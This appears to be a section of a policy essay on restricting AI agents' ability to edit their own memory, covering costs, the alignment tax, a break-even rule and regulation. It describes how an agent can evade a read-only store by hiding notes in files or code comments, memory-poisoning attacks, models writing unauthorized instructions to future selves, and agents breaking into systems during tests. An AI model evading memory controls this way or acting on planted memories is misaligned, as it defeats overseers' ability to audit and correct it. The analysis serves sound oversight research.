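An agent with a read-only memory store can still keep notes elsewhere if it can edit a project's files. It can leave a list in a folder, a comment in the code or a paragraph in the documentation, and read it in a later session. In Claude Code, the official notes are ordinary text files, which Claude reads and edits with its standard file tools. Turning off the notes feature does not remove those tools. Claude can also edit the instructions in CLAUDE.md.

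A read-only store removes self-edited memory only if somebody also resets or reviews the workspace. On Anthropic's platform for developers, whatever the agent has built up disappears at the end of a session unless it is in a memory store. An organization that runs the agent on its own machines would have to clear the workspace itself. Resetting works well for an agent that answers customers' questions, since only the answer needs to survive, but not for one that spends months on a program, because it would delete the program's files.

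The alternative for such an agent is to have programmers review its changes before accepting them into a shared repository, as they often do with one another's. They would see a new paragraph in a shared instruction file. But they would not see Claude Code's own notes, which are stored by default in the user's home directory, outside the repository, or a personal instruction file that the user has excluded from version control. A review meant to enforce a write restriction would have to cover those files too.

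Anthropic warns that Claude treats CLAUDE.md as context and may not follow it strictly. An instruction there is therefore weak protection against note-keeping. A developer can block an action regardless of what Claude decides by using a hook, a script that the harness runs before a tool call. A hook could reject every write to the notes folder. Detecting a note the agent put in a code comment would be much harder, especially since good comments also record why the programmer did something.

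The same gap can distort measurements of how much capability an agent loses when its memory is restricted. If an experimenter removes an agent's memory tool but leaves its files in place between tasks, the agent may keep taking notes in those files. It would then score about the same with or without the tool, and the restriction would appear to have no effect because the agent could still store and reuse notes.

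### Paying when writing and paying when reading

Permissions also affect the resources needed to run an agent. In *Agent Memory*, Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026) measured the model calls, time and energy that ten memory designs use. Their main test drew on LongMemEval and used five conversation histories of about 360,000 tokens each, with 60 questions per history. Every system used Qwen3-32B on one H100 AI processor. The table gives the totals for building all five memories and answering all 300 questions. The calls include those to a smaller model that converts text into numbers so that it can be searched by meaning.

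| System | What it does when writing | Correct answers (%) | Calls | Time | Energy (kJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Indexes the raw text by keyword | 47.0 | 300 | 16 minutes | 582 |
| embedRAG | Indexes the raw text by meaning | 39.8 | 610 | 14 minutes | 495 |
| HippoRAG 2 | Adds a graph of facts | 44.3 | 2,743 | 44 minutes | 1,339 |
| GraphRAG | Adds a graph of people, things and relations | 46.0 | 3,215 | 1.8 hours | 2,082 |
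| Mem0 | Extracts facts, then updates and deletes old ones | 32.0 | 4,538 | 4.0 hours | 4,878 |
| SimpleMem | Condenses the dialogue into short entries | 36.0 | 4,447 | 3.9 hours | 5,481 |
| MIRIX | Sorts information into several specialized stores | 20.0 | 7,655 | 6.0 hours | 8,678 |
| A-Mem | Links notes and revises neighbouring ones | 42.7 | 19,230 | 11.8 hours | 14,864 |
| Letta | Lets the agent manage its memory with tools | 27.7 | 18,394 | 14.4 hours | 15,429 |

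Energy use rises with the model's freedom to write to memory. The two systems that only index raw text used about 500 to 600 kilojoules. Systems in which a language model adds records but doesn't revise old ones used 1,300 to 2,100, the two that consolidate their entries used about 5,000, and those that give the model the most control used 8,700 or more. Accuracy didn't rise with energy use. Keyword search of the raw text had the highest score in the table and nearly the lowest energy use.

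Omri and colleagues generally limited each system to ten retrieved entries, which favoured raw text in the accuracy tests. An entry could be a long passage of conversation or a single extracted fact, so BM25 could show the model far more text than Mem0 could. The tests also reward exact recall, and the researchers caution that keyword search is weaker on questions that require paraphrasing, linking several facts or reasoning about time.

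Letta's cost figure also needs careful interpretation. To keep the local model from overflowing its context window, the researchers fed Letta the history in pieces of 512 tokens, compared with 4,096 for the others. Letta therefore had about eight times as many pieces to process, which probably raised its cost. The researchers also capped its tool calls, because local models sometimes issued hundreds of duplicates, and this probably lowered the cost. The test used a version of Mem0 that still updated and deleted facts, so the Mem0 figures do not describe the add-only version that replaced it.

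Mem0's cost also depends on how well a provider uses its hardware. Mem0 makes many small calls one after another, since it has to look up similar facts before it can decide what to do with each new one. Much of the processor sits idle in the meantime. When Omri and colleagues built memories for ten users at once, the processor completed 9.6 times as many per hour, while its power draw rose only from 342 to 431 watts. The energy for each memory was then about

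431 / (342 × 9.6) = 0.13

of its former level, or roughly an eighth. HippoRAG 2 sends its work in large batches that already keep the processor busy, and it gained only a factor of 1.4. The gap between light and heavy writers in the table is therefore wider than the gap a large provider would face.

Mem0 uses a lot of computation to write its memory but can then answer questions quickly. It took less than 0.1 seconds to respond to a question, whereas a model that read the whole history took about 38 seconds. In a separate average over all the tests in MemoryAgentBench, Mem0 took 2.2 seconds per question, while BM25 took 7.4 because it gives the model long raw passages to read. SimpleMem uses a lot of computation both when writing and when answering. It condenses the conversation in advance, then plans several searches for each question and reviews the results, which took 18.4 seconds on average.

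Whether it is more efficient to use energy when writing memory or when reading it depends on how often the agent uses what it has stored. Building Mem0's memory for one history took about nine times as much energy as BM25 needed to index the same history and answer all 60 questions. Even if Mem0 then used no energy to answer questions, it would have to answer about 540 on that history to save as much energy as it used to build the memory. Sharing the processor among users would probably make that number much lower. A personal assistant that consults the same memory several times a day for years could reach it, but an agent that records thousands of pages of tool output and looks back at few of them would not.

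BM25 searched the log only once per question, so its low cost applies only to logs searched that way. A log costs more to read when the agent searches it repeatedly, as in ReFind, and none of the ten systems did this.

### Growth, storage and delay

An agent that manages its own memory has to compare each new entry with what it already has, so each write uses more tokens as the memory grows. When Omri and colleagues extended one user's history from 64,000 tokens to about a million, the token use of Letta, A-Mem and MIRIX rose faster than the history did. Letta's rose steeply once the history passed 256,000 tokens. Retrieval time hardly changed for any system.

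Storage is a much smaller problem, although people often worry that append-only logs grow forever. A growing log creates search and privacy problems long before it creates a storage problem. embedRAG's index of raw text took up only about 7 megabytes for a million tokens, so 100,000 users with that much history each would need about 0.7 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Mem0 merges facts, but its store was still larger, at about 12 megabytes, and HippoRAG 2's reached about 62. None of the systems discarded old material by default.

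Memory that takes a lot of processing to write can also be out of date when the next session starts. The researchers replayed 20 sets of linked physics tasks with a new session every five seconds. BM25 recorded a session in about a millisecond, while Mem0 and MIRIX typically took around ten seconds and sometimes more than 100 seconds. An operator then has to make the next session wait or let it run on old information. If James's partner reported the break-up and opened a new chat a few seconds later, the assistant might still call James their boyfriend. Few people start conversations that quickly, but agents that hand tasks to one another might. Anthropic's older daily summaries could be a day behind, although edits that the user requested in a chat took effect by the next conversation.

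Developers can cut these costs without changing who may write to memory. *LycheeMemory V2* groups several exchanges on one subject, calls a language model once per group, and adds the resulting records to an append-only store. Its developers report using 86.0% fewer tokens than A-Mem to build memories on LoCoMo, and 75.9% fewer on LongMemEval. Developers can sometimes use a smaller model to write the memories, too. GraphRAG's accuracy stayed at about 47 to 48% when a model with 1.7 billion parameters replaced GPT-4o mini as the writer. MIRIX failed completely with the smaller model, which could not produce the strictly formatted tool calls MIRIX needs.

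Computing requirements have already affected who gets memory. OpenAI reports cutting the computation needed to run dreaming for free users to about a fifth of what it had been, and says it could offer them a version of acceptable quality that was practical at that scale only after this reduction.

### What adoption can show about usefulness

OpenAI calls memory a critical part of ChatGPT and describes running it for hundreds of millions of users. It pays to rewrite memories in the background at that scale, which is evidence that it expects a benefit. But that benefit may not be better answers, and its own comparisons do not isolate the effect of rewriting.

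In one example, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure in an underwater photography setup. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general list of equipment. With memory, it recommends a particular trigger that fits the user's camera, housing and flash. The second answer is better, but a search of old chats or a profile written by the user could also have supplied the camera model.

OpenAI also tested three generations of its memory on recalling facts, following preferences and accounting for the passage of time. It reports improvements, including a substantial one on questions about time. Each generation changed how ChatGPT gathered information and how it revised what it had stored, so the gains could come from either change. Dates can also help a model account for time without rewriting its memory. Claude Code stamps its notes with the date of the last change, which helps Claude judge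 how current a fact is. Similarly, a dated log entry about a trip in July would let a model work out in August that the trip was over.

User counts would be even weaker evidence about write permissions. Anthropic turns memory on by default for its Free, Pro and Max plans, so a count of accounts with memory would include people who have never opened the settings page. Choices that take some effort are better evidence of whether people value the feature. A company on Claude's Team plan has memory only if an owner turns it on, and Claude saves sensitive topics only if a user opts in. Useful data would include how many owners and users opt in and how many later opt out, though marketing could also influence these choices.

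Retention can also be a misleading measure. A user whose assistant has gathered two years of context may stay because starting again elsewhere would be tedious, even if a rival gives better answers. Anthropic offers an experimental tool for moving memories between assistants, which should reduce this effect if it works well. Renewal rates could also be higher among users whose assistants have long memories simply because the people who like a product most use it longest.

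Anthropic doesn't offer Claude's chat memory to organizations with public-sector agreements or agreements under HIPAA, the American law on health records. These organizations still use Claude, which shows that an assistant can be worth having without stored memory. It doesn't show that memory would be of little use to them, because they lack it as a result of privacy law and contracts.

To separate these explanations, a developer could randomly assign consenting users to one of three assistants running the same model: one that rewrites its memory, one that only searches past chats, or one that reads a profile the user maintains. The developer could then count how often users had to repeat or correct something, and measure how much of their work they finished. The difference between the first two groups would be an estimate of how much less capable an append-only rule makes the assistant in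 ordinary use. OpenAI's published examples compare memory with no memory, and a test of that kind could not isolate the effect of the rule.

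## Whether competition would remove write restrictions

Suppose a developer ran such a trial and the assistant that rewrites its memory came out ahead. The developer would then have a commercial reason to lift any write restriction, and so would its competitors. The argument that restrictions will not last generalizes from this case. It has four premises:

1. An agent with self-edited memory is more useful than the best agent the restriction permits.
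2. Buyers notice the difference and move to whoever offers the better agent.
3. The gain exceeds whatever self-editing costs the firm that deploys the agent.
4. No law, contract or common standard stops the firm from lifting the restriction.

If all four premises are true, firms will drop the restriction. The premise about buyers is unnecessary for a firm that uses the agent for its own work, because that firm would gain even if no customer noticed.

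### The alignment tax

Safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for what developers give up to make an AI system safe. This can include time, computation and performance as well as money, according to markovial and Dakara's Alignment Forum entry on the term. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the less safe system. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes two ways of dealing with a higher tax, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*. One is to get firms to accept it, either by persuading them individually or by helping them coordinate. The other is to reduce it by making safer methods work better.

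DeChant accepts that storing memories in a format people can detach might leave agents less capable than humans in some respects, but argues that researchers who study the risks early can steer development towards designs that are both safe and effective.

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divides the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: worse performance, the work of developing the safer version, and delay before release. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) makes a similar division into performance, cost and date. A write restriction can impose all three taxes. The lost capability is a performance tax, a human-curated store takes labour, and human approval adds a delay, although this delay recurs with every entry instead of coming once before release.

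Leike argues that firms in a highly competitive market can't sustain a large tax unless somebody enforces a standard on all of them. Even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch to another. Leike cites OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which had tighter safety limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. Leike acknowledges that the products also differed in other ways. For example, Stable Diffusion was free to download.

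The tax can also be negative, when a safety technique improves the product. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to base models of similar size, which had only learned to predict text. In human ratings, a version with 1.3 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI needed no outside pressure to keep a safety technique that customers liked. Mem0's move to add-only storage looks similar. The company dropped updates and deletions because it thought they were making its product worse.

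### Tools and agents

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives a more general reason to expect restrictions to fail. A tool AI only supplies information, such as a suggested route, and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, while an agent AI takes the action itself. Branwen argues that agents will win economically because people want results more than advice, and that they will also become more intelligent because a system that can choose its own data, computation and experiments learns more than one that can't. Branwen expects long-term memory to be among the resources that agents learn to use better.

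Branwen gives a short proof that an agent always does at least as well as a tool. An agent can always choose not to act, in which case it matches the tool, and when acting helps, it does better. The same reasoning applies to memory, since an agent that may rewrite its notes can also leave them alone.

But the proof holds only if, as Branwen states, the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. GPT-5.4 had evidently not learned this on ARC-AGI Stream, where its accuracy rose when researchers stopped it from rewriting lessons. A later model might learn it. A restriction that does no harm today could then become harmful, even if the people who adopted it had measured its effect correctly.

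A write restriction also takes away much less than Branwen's comparison assumes. An agent with an append-only log can still search, plan, run code and send messages, so it keeps most of an agent's economic advantage over a tool. Branwen's essay links to a contrary view, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. SkillOS is a small example of how specialization might work for memory, since its executor improved without being able to write skills.

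The economic argument applies most directly to human approval. Branwen bases it on Amdahl's law, which states that speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose an agent works for nine minutes and then waits one minute for a person to approve a memory. Removing the approval would save a tenth of the time. If a later model did the same work in 54 seconds, the one-minute wait would take up more than half the total, and removing it would more than double the agent's output. This holds only if the agent must wait. If it can start the next task while the entry is pending, approval delays only the use of that entry.

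Branwen concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption" of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

### Whether self-editing is better, and whether buyers can tell

The experiments support the first premise for some restrictions but not others. Agents usually did better with some record of their past than with none, so a firm that banned all memory would lose performance. On website tasks, written lessons helped more than raw records of past attempts, which creates some pressure against banning notes. But those agents only added lessons, and permission to rewrite old ones brought no consistent gain over a good searchable log.

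Buyers would notice a missing memory at once, because they would have to repeat themselves in every session. A small difference between two kinds of memory would be much harder to notice. Suppose one product completes 70% of tasks and another 68%. A buyer who tried them on separate samples would need about 8,400 tasks per product to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running both products on the same tasks would reduce that number, but few buyers run trials nearly that large. A large provider can do so by randomly assigning users to the two kinds of memory, so it may know about a two-point gap that its customers can't detect.

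Customers also judge an assistant by its results, not by whether it may edit its own memory. If an assistant correctly calls James an ex-boyfriend, the user can't tell whether it rewrote a note or found the later message in a log. Leike's point about easy switching applies less to a personal assistant that stores years of a user's history than to a model behind a programming interface. An established assistant could therefore be slightly less capable than its competitors for some time without losing many users, though a new assistant with the same disadvantage might fail to attract them.

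### A break-even rule

The third premise is about money, and a simple rule can test it. A firm that cares only about its own finances keeps a write restriction if

lost task value + curation labour < expected incident loss avoided.

In symbols, the condition is

*N* × *v* × *g* + *C* < *s* × Δ*p* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of tasks in a year, *v* is the value of completing one, and *g* is the fraction of tasks not completed because of the restriction. *C* is the yearly cost of writing and checking entries. On the right, *D* is the total loss from a serious incident, Δ*p* is how much the restriction reduces the yearly chance of one, and *s* is the share of the loss that the firm would bear.

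Suppose a firm's agent handles 100,000 tasks a year, each worth $5. Restricting the agent to a human-curated memory store lowers its success rate by two percentage points, which costs 100,000 × $5 × 0.02 = $10,000, and curation costs another $8,000. The restriction also cuts the chance of a $1 million loss by two percentage points, which saves 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20,000 on average. The firm gains $2,000 overall and keeps the restriction. If customers or strangers would bear half of the loss, the firm saves only $10,000 and drops the restriction.

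The table adds cases in which an automatic log replaces the curated store, so curation costs nothing. In the last two cases, the agent also does one point better under the restriction.

| Case | Lost task value | Curation | Incident loss avoided by the firm | Net gain from the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated store, firm bears the whole loss | $10,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Curated store, firm bears half | $10,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 | −$8,000 |
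| Automatic log, firm bears half | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Automatic log with a one-point gain, firm bears half | −$5,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Automatic log with a one-point gain, firm bears none | −$5,000 | $0 | $0 | $5,000 |

If the restriction improves capability and the log is maintained automatically, a firm with no concern for safety would still keep the restriction. At the other extreme, a firm would keep the curated store only if it bore more than 90% of the loss. The store's $2,000 margin would also disappear if the two-point gap drove away customers who brought in $2,000 of profit.

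If the firm bears the whole loss, and the chance of an incident and the cost of curation stay the same, the curated store stops paying for itself above 120,000 tasks a year. In practice, the chance of an incident and the cost of curation would probably both rise with use. Still, the rule suggests that firms will drop restrictions first on agents that do many low-stakes tasks, and last on agents that do a few dangerous ones.

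A firm can sometimes recover lost performance by paying for more computation. Leike proposes measuring a performance tax by the extra computation needed to offset it. If one more search of the log, at three cents per task, recovered the two points, the firm would pay $3,000 instead of losing $10,000. The automatic log that only broke even would then be worth $7,000 a year.

The table holds the reduction in risk constant to show the effect of the other terms, but a log might prevent fewer incidents than a store in which a person has read every entry. The rule also counts only expected losses. If a $1 million loss would bankrupt a firm, the firm has reason to pay more than $20,000 to reduce the chance of that loss by two percentage points, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim.

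### Incidents involving writable memory

Nobody has published figures from which a firm could calculate Δ*p*, but there is evidence that people are trying to exploit writable memory. Over 60 days, security researchers at Microsoft (2026) found 50 attempts to plant promotional entries in the memories of AI assistants, typically by asking an assistant to remember a company as a trusted source. The attempts came from 31 legitimate companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance.

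The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, gives the number of companies as more than 50, which appears to be the number of attempts. Microsoft found the attempts by examining links in email traffic. It reports that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, but does not report how many succeeded or what harm they did. Microsoft sells software that detects such links, which gives it a reason to stress the danger.

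The potential damage is greater when an agent can act on what it remembers. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco describes a since-fixed flaw that let an attacker compromise Claude Code's memory. A single bad entry could spread to other sessions, users and subordinate agents. Habler wants organizations to govern an agent's memory as strictly as passwords, with records of where each entry came from, expiry dates, and explicit authorization. Models can also cause trouble without an attacker. According to Popular AI's *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (2026), OpenAI found 27 summaries from one training run in which its models had written unauthorized instructions to themselves.

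These cases don't show that large losses are common. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that attackers are not yet using the technique widely and that most demonstrations come from researchers. This is compatible with Microsoft's account, since the companies it found were seeking publicity rather than stealing money or data. For now, many firms could reasonably estimate that the incident losses they would avoid are low, though one costly, well-publicized case could quickly change that estimate.

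How much a restriction would help depends on its form. If an agent can save a planted claim as the user's preference, the claim will look legitimate in every later session. An append-only log would also contain the hostile text, because the harness copies everything, but it could label the text with its source, though an agent might still read the text and obey it. Human approval would show the proposed entry to the user, who might question an entry about a company they had never mentioned. Whether or not the attack succeeds, a log kept out of the agent's reach helps with the later investigation, because neither the agent nor an attacker who controls it can erase the evidence.

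### Audits, liability and law

The fourth premise is largely true today, but official advice already favours limits on what agents can change. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), one of the American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The agencies recommend never giving agents broad or unrestricted access, and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also acknowledge that the relevant standards are immature.

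In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organization gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks it to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. According to *When Software Starts Acting on Its Own*, a commentary on the guidance, the agencies want logs that agents cannot write to and that record how agents use their memories. The agencies also recommend human approval for decisions. An organization could follow the advice on logs with little effort and still let its agents edit a separate notebook, but human approval would take staff time for as long as the agents ran.

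The recommendation to use agents only for low-risk tasks could unintentionally give firms less reason to restrict memory writes. If a firm follows it, an incident would do less harm, so the firm would gain less from a restriction. The restriction matters most to firms that ignore the advice and give their agents sensitive work.

Buyers can demand restrictions before any law requires them. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, launched one for agents in December 2025 (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*). The list includes memory and context poisoning. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of that entry describes the central problem as an agent carrying untrusted input forward instead of merely processing it. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* adds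 the list to an AI governance framework for financial firms. OWASP has since added an Agent Control Standard, and its *Identifying and tackling the risks of Gen AI systems and applications* argues that businesses can't rely on agents whose workings they can't inspect.

None of this obliges a vendor to act, but a bank's auditors can question every supplier about a shared list of risks, and a supplier that can't show who changed an agent's memory may lose the contract. For that supplier, the auditors' demand in effect adds to the right side of the break-even rule. The supplier can satisfy the auditors more easily with an append-only log than with a promise of good behaviour, because they can inspect the permissions and records themselves. But in another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker acts through a trusted agent's identity, so the log is intact but makes the attacker's actions look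 legitimate.

Liability raises *s*, the share of the loss that the firm bears. In the invented example, a rule that raised the firm's share from half to the whole loss would make it keep the curated store. But liability requires somebody to trace the harm to the memory. Experts quoted by IT Pro warn that a bad entry may have no visible effect for weeks or months, and by then an agent with full write access may have changed or deleted the entry. A complete log makes the cause easier to prove, which helps an injured customer but also gives a careless firm a reason not to keep one. Liability therefore works better alongside a duty to keep records.

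The European Union's AI Act contains such a duty. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, though the obligations for these systems have yet to take effect. The article doesn't forbid an agent to edit its own notes. A log from which nothing could ever be removed would conflict with Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. An operator could avoid this conflict by keeping a log that the agent can't change but that the operator can delete from on request.

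Governments might also want agents to have reliable memories. DeChant suggests that a state could inspect an agent's memories to check that nobody was using it for military purposes, perhaps under an export agreement. The inspection would be of little use if the agent could rewrite those memories.

Unlike liability, a common standard would keep firms from losing customers to each other over the restriction, if every competitor accepted the same two-point loss in capability. The loss would remain, however, and Leike points out that even without competitors, firms have a reason to avoid a safety technique that reduces capability, because a less capable product is worth less to customers. An enforced standard would also need inspections, because otherwise firms could adopt it publicly and quietly let their agents keep notes elsewhere.

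### Voluntary restraint in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. It dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. As the competition argument predicts, a firm that had made a costly, voluntary promise alone then made it depend on what its rivals were doing.

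In August, however, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work, without waiting for competitors to agree to do the same, after their agents had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

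The pauses show that a firm will sometimes accept a large loss when it has just seen what can go wrong. They are weaker evidence about permanent rules, because a pause ends, while the losses from a write restriction continue for as long as it is in place. Memory failures may also be less likely to prompt a firm to act. A break-in is sudden and has an obvious victim, while a bad note may distort an agent's decisions for months before anyone traces the problem to it. But a small loss of capability is far easier to bear than idle training hardware, so a firm willing to pause might also be willing to keep a log.

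### A full ban, an append-only rule and human approval

Of the possible restrictions, competition is most likely to remove a full ban, under which an agent keeps nothing between sessions except what people write for it. Users can tell when an assistant doesn't remember them, the largest assistants already offer memory, and somebody has to pay for the curation. Such a ban can last where tasks are short and unrelated, or where a contract or privacy law rules out stored memories anyway. A hospital, for example, may accept a less convenient assistant because it has no lawful alternative. Elsewhere, staff under pressure would probably let the agent keep notes in ordinary files, even if the ban remained official policy.

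An append-only rule is much more likely to survive competition, particularly if it covers the log and leaves the agent a separate notebook to edit. The harness can write the log automatically, the file system can enforce the rule, and the developer can use the record to find faults. Few firms would gain anything by letting an agent alter such a record. A rule that also forbids the agent to rewrite its own notes could last while rewriting brings no reliable gain. If models became good at it, competition would push firms to drop this stricter rule first, and they could do so while still protecting the log.

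A ban on adding any notes would face more competitive pressure, because agents seem to benefit from written lessons. A firm could technically comply with such a ban by having a separate process write the notes. Any safety benefit would then depend on whether that process checked the agent's claims or simply copied them.

Human approval is likely to survive more often as a formality than as a real check. Suppose the firm in the invented example spent its $8,000 on reviewers at $40 an hour. It would get 200 hours, or 72 seconds for each of 10,000 proposed entries. If the agent's work grew tenfold and the budget stayed the same, each entry would get about seven seconds. Branwen describes similar pressure on the people overseeing military drones, whose approval was becoming a rubber stamp as operations expanded. Approval should work better when proposals are rare and their consequences serious,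 or when users review facts about themselves, as in James's case.

Restrictions may also last longer on agents that do safety research inside an AI company, because the company doesn't compete with anyone to sell their output. In Leike's example, the computation for automated alignment research costs 1% as much as developing a new model, so even a tax of 1,000% would raise the cost only to 11% of the development budget. A company could therefore accept slow human approval of these agents' memories, provided that the research kept pace with its more capable models. It would be under much more pressure to lift the restriction on agents that help build those models, since any delay there could put it behind its rivals.
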